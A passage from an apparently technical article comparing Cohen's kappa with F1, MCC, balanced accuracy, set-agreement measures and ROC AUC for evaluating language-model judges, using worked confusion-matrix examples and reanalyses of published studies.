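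Unused labels also affect pooled kappa, since each one adds a "no" from both raters for every item. In a small example from Menzner and Leidner, three annotators marked types of bias in four news sentences and never used 20 of the 31 available types.

| | All 31 types | The 11 types used |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.914 | 0.758 |
| AC1 | 0.903 | 0.646 |
| Pooled kappa, with Scott's model of chance | 0.38 | 0.27 |
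| Weighted average of the separate labels | 0.232 | 0.232 |

Deleting unused labels leaves only the weighted average unchanged. Menzner and Leidner advise against deleting them afterwards just because it improves the result. If annotators considered all 31 types, agreeing that 20 were absent was part of their task.

### Delusions in audio diaries

*Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries* (Chen, Tauscher and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on a multi-label task with very uneven labels. The models read transcripts of 122 audio diaries by people with persecutory thoughts and marked which of 16 types of delusion each contained. According to the gold labels, 58 diaries contained a persecutory delusion and 59 contained no delusion. No other type occurred in more than four diaries.

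The paper gives micro-F1 for each model, along with precision, recall and the number of times each label was used. Those figures are enough to compute both kappas, and to add a judge that marks every diary "persecutory" without reading it:

| | Micro-F1 | Pooled kappa | De Vries kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "persecutory" | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Qwen-3 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
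| GLM-4.6 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

A micro-F1 of 0.74 is much less impressive given that a constant answer, which requires no reading, scores 0.59. With a simpler prompt that only named the categories, GPT-OSS scored 0.649, only slightly more than the constant answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their micro-F1 scores mostly reflect the frequent labels. De Vries kappa shows that the models did learn something from the diaries, but most of it concerns a single label.

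They also compared the models with one another, and here they published both pooled kappa and the plain average:

| | Pooled kappa | Average of the separate kappas | Identical label sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of delusion | 0.73–0.78 | 0.43–0.52 | 74–76% |
| Emotional response | 0.65–0.69 | 0.30–0.41 | 66% |
| Behavioural response | 0.24–0.42 | 0.09–0.20 | 48–58% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the lower averages to weaker agreement on rare categories, but for types of delusion this explains about half of the drop. De Vries kappa, calculated from the label counts, is between 0.58 and 0.61 for the three pairs of models. The drop from 0.73–0.78 to that level comes from removing credit for the agreement expected because persecutory delusions are common. Only the further drop to 0.43–0.52 comes from giving rare types the same weight as common ones.

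The unweighted average of kappa over all the types is unstable on data like these. GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS each found thought broadcasting, the belief that others can receive one's thoughts, in only one diary. If it was the same diary, kappa for that type is 1, and if not, it is slightly below 0. One diary can therefore change the average by at least 0.06.

The gold labels are also less certain than a reader might assume from the scores. The two psychologists who labelled the diaries agreed in only 61.8% of cases on whether a delusion was present, and a third expert then settled their disagreements. If each psychologist had found delusions in about half the diaries, their kappa would be roughly 0.24.

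Some measures make rare labels look less consistent than they are, though rare labels may well be harder to apply consistently too. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) had a language model answer a separate yes-or-no question for each label, and found a correlation of 0.80 between how common a label was and how consistently the model assigned it in repeated runs. It measured consistency with positive specific agreement, which is the same as F1 between two sets of labels. Two raters who each say "yes" at random to a share p of the items have an expected score of about p, so part of the correlation comes from the measure itself.

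### Seven criteria for replies to users with psychosis

Safety evaluations often have the same structure, with a judge checking each response against several criteria, any number of which may apply. The psychosis study mentioned at the start used seven criteria. Four chatbots answered 16 messages each, which gave 64 replies and 448 yes-or-no judgments. Two people independently made all 448 judgments, with a kappa of 0.80, and then agreed on a label wherever they had differed.

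| Judge | Overall kappa with the human consensus |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 |
| Majority vote of the three models | 0.74 |
| Qwen | 0.68 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.56 |

The values for single models are averages over 25 runs. Kappas for the separate criteria ranged from 0.34 for Kimi to 1.00 for Gemini. Gemini scored 1.00 on "no referral", where a judge only has to check whether the reply recommends professional help. The majority vote reached 0.97 on that criterion but 0.34 on whether a reply embellished the user's delusion. The researchers attribute the low value to that criterion being fairly abstract. The overall 0.74 is therefore not a reliable guide for someone who wants to count embellished delusions.

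If the overall values are pooled over the 448 judgments, as the description suggests, they may also include credit for giving the usual answer for each criterion. This credit can be large even with seven labels. Suppose two criteria applied to 80% of the replies and the other five to 10%. A judge that always answered "yes" to the first two and "no" to the rest would be right 87% of the time and have a pooled kappa of 0.69, slightly above Qwen's result. The real judges did better than that on at least some criteria, since such a judge would have a kappa of 0 on each one. Still, an overall value of 0.68 is hard to interpret without the seven separate values and the frequency of each criterion.

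Each separate value is based on just 64 replies, so one error can lower it noticeably. If a criterion applies to six of them and the judge misses one, kappa falls from 1 to 0.90. The researchers warn that their results for single criteria may change with more data.

*The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of teams of language models, used a judge to look for failures at four stages of the teams' work. It reports a separate kappa for each stage and no combined value. The judge's kappas against the majority vote of four experts were 0.71, 0.67, 0.73 and 0.51. An average of 0.65 would have hidden the weaker agreement at the last stage. On the first stage, the experts agreed with one another much less (0.40) than the judge agreed with their majority (0.71). The paper's explanation is that voting evens out differences in how strict each expert is.

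### Comparing whole sets of labels

An evaluator can measure how similar the judge's set of labels is to the gold set instead of splitting the task into decisions. The strictest measure is exact match, which counts only identical sets. Cohen's formula can be applied if the evaluator treats each distinct set as one label, but when there are many possible sets, kappa is almost equal to the exact-match rate. Fifty labels can form 1,225 different pairs, so unless a few pairs dominate, hardly any matches happen by chance.

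Exact match gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Both judges in the news example score 0 on it, because one never assigns a narrower topic and the other never assigns a common one. Exact match and F1 can also move in opposite directions. In the study that used Reuters stories, repeating one processing step raised exact match while F1 fell.

Two common measures give partial credit. The Jaccard index divides the number of labels that both sets contain by the number that appear in either. MASI, which Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2006, multiplies the Jaccard index by a penalty factor. The factor is 1 for identical sets, 2/3 if one set contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has a label the other lacks, and 0 if they share nothing. For an article with the gold labels "politics" and "elections", chosen from a list of 50, the scores are:

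| Judge's labels | Decisions correct | Jaccard | MASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, elections | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Elections | 98% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Politics, business | 96% | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Business | 94% | 0 | 0 |

A completely wrong answer still gets 94% of the decisions right, because both sides agree that 47 other topics do not apply. Jaccard and MASI ignore those shared omissions. Menzner and Leidner argue that the choice should depend on the task. When aircraft engineers go through a checklist of possible defects, leaving a box empty is a finding, and agreement on it should count. It means much less if the list is long and most of its labels were never plausible. (If neither side assigns any label, the Jaccard index is 0/0, and evaluators usually count it as a match. For the audio diaries, that convention would affect almost half the items.)

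Neither the Jaccard index nor MASI corrects for chance by itself. Krippendorff's alpha does, and it can use any measure of distance, including one minus either of these. It divides the average distance between the two label sets given to the same item by the average distance between label sets drawn at random from the whole data, and subtracts the result from one. *Evaluating the Capabilities of Large Language Models for Multi-label Emotion Understanding* (2024) lists alpha among the measures that do not support multi-label annotation by several people. That is true of Cohen's and Fleiss' kappas in their usual form, but not of alpha with a set distance.

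For the two judges in the news example, the correction reverses the order:

| | Always "politics" and "business" | One narrower topic per article |
|---|---|---|
| Average Jaccard index | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Average MASI | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Alpha with Jaccard distance | −0.24 | 0.26 |

Alpha is negative for the first judge because, like Scott's pi, it pools the labels from both sides before calculating chance agreement. A weighted kappa keeps the two sets of labels separate and would give the first judge exactly 0 and the second 0.29. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) uses this kind of weighted kappa for language-model annotation, comparing whole label sets instead of single grades.

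#### What chance means for a set

A random judge that assigns one label per item can be defined by label frequencies alone, but for one that assigns sets, we must also decide how many labels it assigns and which ones go together. Alpha and weighted kappa avoid this decision by shuffling complete sets between items, so that the random judge produces the same combinations as the real one. The overlap kappa of Mezzich and colleagues, which Moons and Vandervieren describe, takes the same approach and measures similarity with the Jaccard index.

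Drawing each label separately can give a very different baseline from shuffling whole label sets. Suppose two labels always occur together, on half the items, and the other half have no label. A judge that assigns both labels or neither, at random and equally often, will match the gold set on 50% of the items. If chance is calculated for the two labels separately, all four combinations are equally likely, so the expected agreement is only 25% and the judge scores (0.50 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.33 despite labeling at random. Shuffling whole sets gives a baseline of 50% and a score of 0. De Vries kappa avoids this problem because it scores each decision separately and its expected agreement is the same whether or not labels occur together.

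*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a large collection of labelled web pages, uses a third method. Annotators could give a page up to two labels, so its researchers calculated chance agreement by modelling annotators who choose labels at random. Each simulated annotator draws a first label according to its usual frequency and sometimes a second from the remaining labels. The formula for chance agreement depends on whether each annotator gives one label or two. The second label depends on the first only in that the two must differ. Real annotators are more likely to combine related labels, which would make chance matches on both labels more common than the model predicts. Using average kappa, the researchers found that every human annotator agreed more with two strong language models than with the other humans.

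## How kappa compares with F1, balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation

Judge B has higher accuracy and kappa than Judge A, but some other common measures rank Judge A first on the same 1,000 responses. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It is equivalent to Youden's J, rescaled so that chance is 0.5 instead of 0. The Matthews correlation (MCC) is the Pearson correlation between the gold labels and the judge's labels, with one class coded as 1 and the other as 0.

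| | Judge A | Judge B | Never flags anything | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.847 | 0.895 | 0.917 | 0.083 |
| F1, violations | 0.452 | 0.472 | 0 | 0.153 |
| F1, no violation | 0.911 | 0.942 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.681 | 0.707 | 0.478 | 0.077 |
| Kappa | 0.379 | 0.416 | 0 | 0 |
| MCC | 0.427 | 0.423 | undefined | undefined |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.807 | 0.746 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
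| Youden's J | 0.614 | 0.491 | 0 | 0 |

Judge A scores much higher than judge B on balanced accuracy and J, and slightly higher on MCC. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024) point out in *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure* that the gold labels fix the size of each class, so only two numbers in the matrix can vary independently between judges. Here they can be the violations found and the false alarms, and any single score has to weigh one against the other. Judge A finds 16 more violations than B and raises 64 more false alarms, so A scores higher on a measure that counts a violation found as worth more than about four false alarms.

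Each formula implies such an exchange rate. To find it, one can ask how many new false alarms would cancel the gain from finding one more violation:

| | Starting from Judge A | Starting from Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| Kappa | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| F1, violations | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| MCC | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| Balanced accuracy, J | 11.0 | 11.0 |

The rates for kappa and F1 are below four, so B scores higher on both. Those for MCC lie on either side of four, so the judges nearly tie. For J the rate is the number of acceptable responses per violation, 917/83, which is the same for every judge on this gold set, while the rates for kappa, F1 and MCC vary with the judge. For F1 the rate is (2 − F1)/F1, so a judge with a lower F1 gets more credit for an extra hit.

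### What each formula divides by

Judge A finds 63 violations, about 47 more than its flags would have hit at random. Judge B finds 47, about 37 more than chance. Powers (2012), in *The Problem with Kappa*, writes J, MCC and kappa as this same surplus divided by three different quantities. With p for prevalence, q for the share of responses the judge flags, and the surplus as a share of all items:

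- J = surplus / [p(1 − p)]
- MCC = surplus / √[p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)]
- kappa = surplus / {½ [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]}

The divisor for J does not contain q, so it is the same for both judges, and A's larger surplus gives it the higher J. The other two divisors are larger for A because it flags 196 responses, compared with B's 116.

Delgado and Tibau describe the link between kappa and MCC in another way. Delgado and Tibau show that, with two classes, kappa is the harmonic mean and MCC the geometric mean of the same two coefficients. These turn out to be recall and precision with chance removed:

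- corrected recall = (recall − q) / (1 − q)
- corrected precision = (precision − p) / (1 − p)

Both coefficients average zero for a judge that flags at random, because its expected recall is q and its expected precision is p. The recall and precision coefficients are 0.700 and 0.260 for Judge A, and 0.509 and 0.351 for Judge B. Kappa is the harmonic mean of the two coefficients, which is closer to the smaller one than their geometric mean, the MCC, so A's poor precision lowers its kappa more than its MCC.

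Kappa is therefore built like F1, which is the harmonic mean of recall and precision without the correction. When violations and flags are both rare, p and q are close to zero, the correction has little effect, and kappa approaches F1. Suppose someone adds 9,000 acceptable responses to the test set and both judges pass all of them:

| | Judge A, 1,000 items | Judge B, 1,000 items | Judge A, 10,000 items | Judge B, 10,000 items |
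|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, violations | 0.452 | 0.472 | 0.452 | 0.472 |
| Kappa | 0.379 | 0.416 | 0.445 | 0.467 |
| MCC | 0.427 | 0.423 | 0.488 | 0.474 |
| Youden's J | 0.614 | 0.491 | 0.746 | 0.559 |

F1 does not change with the number of true negatives, because its formula leaves them out. This is convenient when the number of negatives is arbitrary, as when a search could have returned any number of irrelevant documents. It is a drawback when the judge's job includes correctly passing acceptable responses.

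Kappa can agree closely with F1. In *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues used data from a weather service to compare six versions of a rain forecast, each with a different probability threshold for predicting rain. Kappa and F1 disagreed about which of two versions was better in 3.3% of comparisons, kappa and MCC in 6.7%, and kappa and balanced accuracy in 58.9%. But for seven programs that sorted film reviews into five grades of sentiment, kappa and balanced accuracy gave identical rankings. FastText ranked second on both measures and fifth on accuracy.

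F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. If "no violation" is the positive class, the classifier that never flags anything has an F1 of 0.957, higher than either judge's. Macro-F1 doesn't require choosing a positive class, but the name is used for two formulas. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, explains that some researchers average the F1 scores of the classes, while others average precision and recall over the classes and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. The results can differ by as much as 0.5. In the running example, the two formulas rank the judges in opposite orders, since the first gives 0.681 for A and 0.707 for B, and the second gives 0.719 for A and 0.712 for B. Opitz found that only about a quarter of 42 overview papers for recent shared tasks in language processing gave a formula for their metric.

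### When the measures coincide

Delgado and Tibau prove that kappa equals MCC whenever the confusion matrix is symmetric, for any number of classes. A two-class matrix is symmetric when there are as many misses as false alarms. In that case p equals q, and J also equals kappa and MCC.

Kappa also coincides with balanced accuracy, up to rescaling, when the k gold classes are equally large. Opitz gives the relation:

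kappa = (balanced accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

With two classes, the right-hand side is J. MCC does not simplify in this way. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, illustrates the difference with three classifiers that each make 450 errors on 500 positive and 500 negative items. The first makes 225 misses and 225 false alarms, the second makes only misses, and the third makes only false alarms. Kappa and J are 0.10 for all three. MCC is 0.10 for the first and 0.23 for the other two, because q(1 − q) shrinks when a classifier uses one label far more than the other.

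Ferrer regards this as a defect, since frequent use of a label is neither good nor bad in itself. Opitz has a similar complaint and finds kappa slightly easier to interpret than MCC, because kappa's denominator is the gain a perfect classifier would make over chance.

### Association and agreement

A correlation measures whether two sets of labels vary together, which can differ from whether they match when there are three or more classes. Suppose a judge labels 300 customer messages, 100 each about billing, delivery and other topics. It labels every billing message "delivery", every delivery message "other" and every message about another topic "billing". Every label is wrong, but anyone who knew this pattern could recover all the gold labels.

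Cramér's V, a common measure of association for tables, captures the second fact. It rescales the chi-squared statistic, which compares the counts in a table with those expected by chance, to run from 0 to 1:

V = √[chi-squared / (number of items × (k − 1))]

Chi-squared is 600 for this table, so V is √(600/600) = 1. Kappa is −0.5, as it is whenever three labels are equally common and none of the answers match. The multi-class version of MCC is also −0.5, since it counts an answer as correct only when the two labels are the same.

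V therefore can't replace kappa when the labels have fixed meanings, but comparing the two can help find mistakes. A high V with a low kappa suggests that someone mixed up the label names, or that the judge consistently applies a different rule from the annotators. With two labels, V is the absolute value of MCC, so reversing all of a judge's labels leaves V unchanged.

### Choosing a judge to compare models

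Collot and colleagues argue most directly against using kappa to assess judges. In their setting, evaluators use a judge to estimate how often different models break a rule, then compare the models. They hold that chance agreement is irrelevant once the truth is known, and they also object to kappa's dependence on prevalence.

J, the measure they recommend, also corrects for chance, which weakens the first objection. J is zero for a constant classifier and averages zero for a random one. Powers treats it as a member of the kappa family and writes it as (recall − q)/(1 − p), which differs from the corrected recall above only in its denominator. The real disagreement is about prevalence, which affects kappa but not J when sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

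Collot and colleagues derive J from the comparison they want to make. If a model's true violation rate is x, the judge flags a share

y = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

of its responses. For two models, the second term partly cancels the first, and the difference in flag rates is J times the true difference. Suppose one model breaks the rule in 5% of responses and another in 10%. Judge A would flag 17.6% and 20.6%, a gap of 3.1 points. Judge B would flag 10.0% and 12.4%, a gap of 2.5 points. Both judges shrink the true gap of five points, and B shrinks it more. The derivation requires the same error rates for every model, which fails if, for example, a judge is lenient towards responses from its own model family. Collot and colleagues acknowledge this.

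But how easily a gap can be detected also depends on the noise around it. Judge A flags more responses, so its flag rates vary more from sample to sample. With 1,000 responses from each model, A's gap is 1.75 standard errors and B's is 1.74, compared with 4.3 for perfect labels. The judges are therefore almost equally good at telling these models apart, although A's J is 25% higher. For small differences between models, the number of standard errors is proportional to MCC at a given prevalence, because MCC is J divided by a term that grows with the same sampling noise. This also gives a reason for the extra credit in MCC that Ferrer calls arbitrary.

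The distinction can matter, as a second pair of judges from the same paper shows. They checked 1,000 responses, 200 of which had a format problem. One judge found 50 of the 200 and raised 20 false alarms, while the other found 40 and raised none.

| | 50 found, 20 false alarms | 40 found, no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.830 | 0.840 |
| F1 | 0.370 | 0.333 |
| Youden's J | 0.225 | 0.200 |
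| Kappa | 0.298 | 0.286 |
| MCC | 0.353 | 0.408 |

Collot and colleagues consider the first judge better because of its higher balanced accuracy, and it does preserve more of a true difference between models. But if the models' rates were near 20%, a small difference would be about 16% larger, measured in standard errors, with the second judge. Kappa also ranks the first judge higher here, so it is no better than J for choosing a judge to detect such differences.

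#### The simulation

Collot and colleagues also tested their recommendation in 100,000 simulated scenarios. Each had three judges with randomly drawn error rates and five models with violation rates between 1% and 50%. The best judge was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. The researchers then computed each measure on a separate gold set and checked how often it picked the best judge, and how much ranking accuracy was lost on average by relying on it.

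| Measure used to choose | Picked the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

The advantage over accuracy grew as violations in the gold set became rarer. Beyond 1,000 to 2,000 gold labels, a larger gold set helped little, and the choice of measure mattered more. (The paper is inconsistent about the sizes behind the table. The main text gives 200 responses per model and 800 gold labels, and the appendix gives 2,000 of each.)

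The simulation did not include kappa or MCC, so it cannot show that balanced accuracy is better than either. Its design may also exaggerate balanced accuracy's lead over F1 and accuracy, because it included many judges worse than those evaluators usually have to choose between. The researchers drew sensitivity and the false-alarm rate independently from the range between 0 and 1, so half the judges were worse than chance and tended to rank the models backwards. J, kappa and MCC are all negative for such a judge, but F1 and accuracy can still be fairly high.

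#### Whether prevalence should count

A measure that does not depend on prevalence makes it easier to compare results across test sets. Powers estimates that moving a system to data with the opposite skew roughly halves Cohen's kappa and leaves J unchanged. If 91.7% of responses were violations and the judges kept the same error rates, judge A's kappa would fall from 0.379 to 0.286 and judge B's from 0.416 to 0.156.

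Prevalence matters a great deal, however, to someone who has to act on the flags. Hand and colleagues describe a fraud detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, used where one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent. About 91% of its alerts are false, yet J is 0.98, while kappa is 0.16. For a bank that investigates every alert, kappa would be more informative than J, and precision would be more informative still.

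When developers tune a classifier to maximize kappa, it detects a smaller share of positives if positives are rare. Holzmann and Klar simulated two overlapping groups and, at each prevalence, chose the decision threshold with the highest score on a given measure. With MCC, the resulting classifier detected 77% of positives when they made up 30% of the data, but only 32% when they made up 1%. With an F-score that gives extra weight to recall, detection fell from 87% to 43%. Holzmann and Klar show that kappa has the same weakness, and they propose modified versions of all three measures with a setting that limits the effect. When violations are rare, developers who try several prompts or cut-offs for a judge and keep the one with the highest kappa will therefore tend to select a judge that flags very little.

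### Is kappa incoherent?

Delgado and Tibau make a more basic charge, that kappa can rise as a classifier gets worse. In one of their examples, a classifier has one true positive, one false positive and one true negative, while the number of misses grows:

| Misses | Kappa | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.21 | −0.30 |
| 100 | −0.02 | −0.49 |

As misses increase from 4 to 100, kappa rises back towards zero while MCC keeps falling. The paper finds similar reversals with three classes when nearly all errors are of one kind, and concludes that researchers should not use kappa to compare classifiers.

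The example is correct but has little bearing on the choice between two judges, because kappa is negative throughout the reversal and the test set changes from 5 positive items to 101. On a fixed set of gold labels, correcting one error reduces the observed errors by one and the expected errors by less than one. Kappa is one minus the ratio of observed to expected errors, so it always rises when a judge that is already better than chance corrects an error, however many labels there are. With two labels, Gösgens and colleagues prove that it rises even for judges that are worse than chance, unless the judge's labels or the gold labels are all the same.

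The two measures can still conflict above zero, as they do for Judges A and B. Neither is wrong there, since they weight A's false alarms differently. Delgado and Tibau also cite several researchers who defend kappa, as long as readers consider the marginals. Powers, by contrast, cites three comparisons of kappa with correlation that found no situation in which kappa was preferable.

#### Lists of desirable properties

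Others have tried to settle the question by writing down what a good measure should do. Gösgens and colleagues checked a long list of measures against such properties. For two classes, some of their results are:

| Property | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Kappa | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels always have the same expected score | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Completely wrong labels always get the same lowest score | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
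| Swapping gold and assigned labels changes nothing | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Swapping the two classes changes nothing | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Correcting an error raises the score | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Adding a correct item or removing an error raises the score | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| One can convert the score linearly into a distance | yes | no | no | no | no |

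Kappa fails the sixth property because of cases like Delgado and Tibau's, which with two labels arise only when kappa is below zero. The last property, that a measure behaves like a distance, matters when the gold labels are imperfect. It guarantees that if a judge is close to the gold labels and the gold labels are close to the truth, the judge cannot be far from the truth. Gösgens and colleagues prove that no measure for two classes can combine this guarantee with a fixed score for random labels and a higher score for every corrected error. Kappa and MCC both lack the guarantee because they correct for chance.

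They recommend MCC for two classes. With more than two, MCC loses some of its good properties, so they suggest "symmetric balanced accuracy", the average of recall and precision over all classes. On the running example, this measure is 0.728 for Judge A and 0.714 for Judge B.

Opitz uses a different list of properties, which includes independence from prevalence and leaves out symmetry between gold and assigned labels. Balanced accuracy has all five of these properties, while kappa and MCC have only two, sensitivity to classes and a fixed score for chance. Symmetry is natural when comparing two human coders, but it has no obvious value when one set of labels is the reference. The proofs are sound, but the choice of properties largely determines which metric comes out best.

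The choice of measure affected who won a tweet sentiment classification contest that Opitz reanalysed. The organisers ranked 37 systems by balanced accuracy, and two tied for first place with 68.1%. One of the winners would have come first by kappa and the other fourth. The system in fifth place had the highest accuracy and a recall between 64% and 70% on all three classes, whereas recall for one of the winners ranged from 51% to 88%. Opitz declines to name a best measure and advises researchers to justify the one they use, report more than one, and accept joint winners if there is no good argument for ranking one system above the other.

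### Stating the cost of errors

Ferrer proposes replacing the implicit exchange rates with an explicit one. The evaluator assigns a cost to each kind of error, and the expected cost is the average over all items. Accuracy and balanced accuracy are both special cases. Accuracy gives every error the same cost, and balanced accuracy makes an error more expensive the rarer the item's true class is. On the 1,000 responses, with a false alarm costing 1, the total costs are:

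| Cost of a missed violation | Judge A | Judge B | Never flag | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 153 | 105 | 83 | 917 |
| 2 | 173 | 141 | 166 | 917 |
| 4 | 213 | 213 | 332 | 917 |
| 10 | 333 | 429 | 830 | 917 |
| 40 | 933 | 1,509 | 3,320 | 917 |

If a miss is less than about 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, passing every response without a judge gives the lowest cost. Judge B is best from that ratio up to 4, and Judge A is best from 4 to about 39. Above that, treating every response as a violation gives the lowest cost. Ferrer divides each cost by that of the better constant answer (passing everything or flagging everything), so a judge with a value above 1 is not worth using. At a ratio of 10, the normalised cost is 0.40 for Judge A and 0.52 for Judge B.

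The evaluator can also replace the gold set's prevalence with the prevalence expected in use. If only 2% of responses were violations, A would raise more false alarms for each extra violation it found, and the point at which it overtakes B would rise from 4 to about 18.

People often cannot say how bad a missed violation is, but they may not need an exact figure. To choose between A and B on this gold set, they only need to know whether a miss is worse than four false alarms. Anyone who relies on balanced accuracy is also treating one miss as equal to 11 false alarms on this set, or 99 on a set with 1% violations, probably without having considered it.

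In one literature-screening study, the usual measures barely separate two models. The study, which Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd reanalysed in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, used language models to decide which of about 4,500 papers belonged in a review. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters found 47 of the 172 relevant papers and wrongly included 82 others. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters found 82 relevant papers and wrongly included 281 others.

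| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| MCC | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Youden's J | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Cost, with a miss costing 10 | 1,332 | 1,181 |

Madeyski and colleagues argue that losing a relevant paper does far more harm than reading an irrelevant one, and give 10 to 1 as a plausible ratio. At that ratio, and at any ratio above about 5.7, the smaller model's errors do less total harm. Even so, it lost 52% of the relevant papers, which is not clear from any of the scores in the table. Madeyski and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish the whole confusion matrix and to give priority to the share of relevant papers lost.

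### What an overall kappa can hide

With three or more classes, a single kappa can hide the fact that the judge labels one class badly. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) studied 202,590 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model labelled each conversation as Asking (the user wants information), Doing (the user wants a task done) or Expressing (the user shares feelings or reflections). This classification comes from a 2025 study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, which has the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT*. One of the researchers on the 2026 study labelled 194 conversations by hand without seeing the model's labels.

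Accuracy was 0.81 and kappa 0.55. F1 was 0.84 for Asking and 0.77 for Doing. For Expressing, recall was 0.78 but precision only 0.35, which gives an F1 of about 0.48. The model used this label more than twice as often as the researcher did (0.78/0.35 = 2.2), and nearly two-thirds of the conversations it marked as Expressing were Asking or Doing according to the gold labels. Macro-F1, at 0.70, indicates a problem slightly more clearly than accuracy does, but only the per-label values show that the problem is with Expressing.

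It affects one of the paper's main findings, that Expressing grew from a few percent of conversations to roughly a fifth. If precision is also 0.35 for the most recent conversations, about 13 of those 20 percentage points are false alarms, and the true share is nearer 9%. Because the label covered only a few percent of conversations at the start, the false alarms must have grown, and they would account for at least half of the measured rise.

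That estimate is rough because the precision comes from a small sample that one person labelled. The researchers treat the share of Expressing as a "noisy upper bound". They also explain that many of the disputed conversations combine a personal disclosure with a request, so the growth may well be real under a broader definition of the label. Their other classification, into work, coursework and personal use, had a kappa of 0.82 and no comparably weak class, so the finding that most use is personal is more reliable.

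## How kappa compares with ranking metrics

Kappa measures agreement on the labels of individual items, whereas ranking metrics evaluate an order. Research on language-model judges uses ranking metrics in two ways. Some studies order items by a model's score and check whether the violations come near the top. Others use a judge's labels to rank whole systems, such as search engines, and compare that ranking with the one produced by human labels. A judge can do well on either test and still have a low kappa.

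### Ranking items by score

Many classifiers first compute a score, such as the probability that a response is a violation, and then use a threshold to turn the score into a label. ROC AUC measures how well the scores order the items, and it doesn't require a threshold to be chosen. It is the probability that a random violation has a higher score than a random acceptable response, counting a tie as one half. A perfect order gives an AUC of 1, and scores unrelated to the gold labels give 0.5 on average. AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every threshold.

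The published counts for Judge A and Judge B could come from one model at two thresholds. B flags 116 responses, 47 of them violations. Lowering the threshold could add 80 flags, 16 of them correct, which would give A's confusion matrix. This requires A to flag every response that B flags, and the counts don't show whether it does. If it does, the model could have a single ROC AUC but two kappas, 0.416 at the higher threshold and 0.379 at the lower one.

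The two thresholds divide the responses into three groups. If responses within each group are tied, ROC AUC is 0.82. It could be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.95 depending on the order within the groups, so two confusion matrices give fairly little information about the full curve.

Average precision also scores the order, but concentrates on the top of the list. It goes down the list from the highest score, notes the precision each time it reaches a violation, and averages these values. With tied groups the formula is:

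average precision = sum over thresholds of (gain in recall × precision at that threshold)

For the three groups it is 0.31. In a random order, precision is about equal to the prevalence at any depth, so the baseline for average precision is 0.083 on these responses and 0.5 on an evenly split set. The baseline for ROC AUC is always 0.5, because each comparison involves one violation and one acceptable response, however many there are of each. If both thresholds kept their sensitivity and specificity, the measures would change with prevalence as follows:

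| Prevalence | ROC AUC | Average precision | Kappa, lower threshold (A) | Kappa, higher threshold (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 8.3% | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 1% | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Which threshold has the higher kappa depends on prevalence, because prevalence changes how many false alarms come with each additional violation found. Moving from the higher threshold to the lower one flags another 19% of the violations and another 7% of the acceptable responses. In 1,000 responses, that adds 96 detected violations and 35 false alarms if the responses are evenly split, 16 and 64 at a prevalence of 8.3%, and about 2 and 69 at 1%.

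This rising penalty explains why tuning for kappa favours classifiers that flag very little when positives are rare, a weakness that Holzmann and Klar described. It also means that a threshold tuned for kappa on an enriched test set will flag too many items to maximise kappa on data where violations are rare.

Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold that maximises Youden's J, which does not change with prevalence. J is the vertical distance between a threshold's point on the ROC curve and the diagonal that represents guessing. They add that tuning needs labelled data separate from the gold set, because otherwise the threshold is fitted to the same items used to test it. In their data, J correlated with ROC AUC at 0.88 and with F1 at 0.56.

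ROC AUC cannot replace kappa for a judge that is already in use. A model that scores every violation above every acceptable response has an AUC of 1, but if its threshold is so high that it flags nothing, its kappa is 0. AUC also includes parts of the curve that nobody would use, such as thresholds at which half the acceptable responses are flagged. AUC is more useful for choosing a model whose threshold has not been set, or one that will sort a queue for human reviewers.

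#### When the model returns only a label

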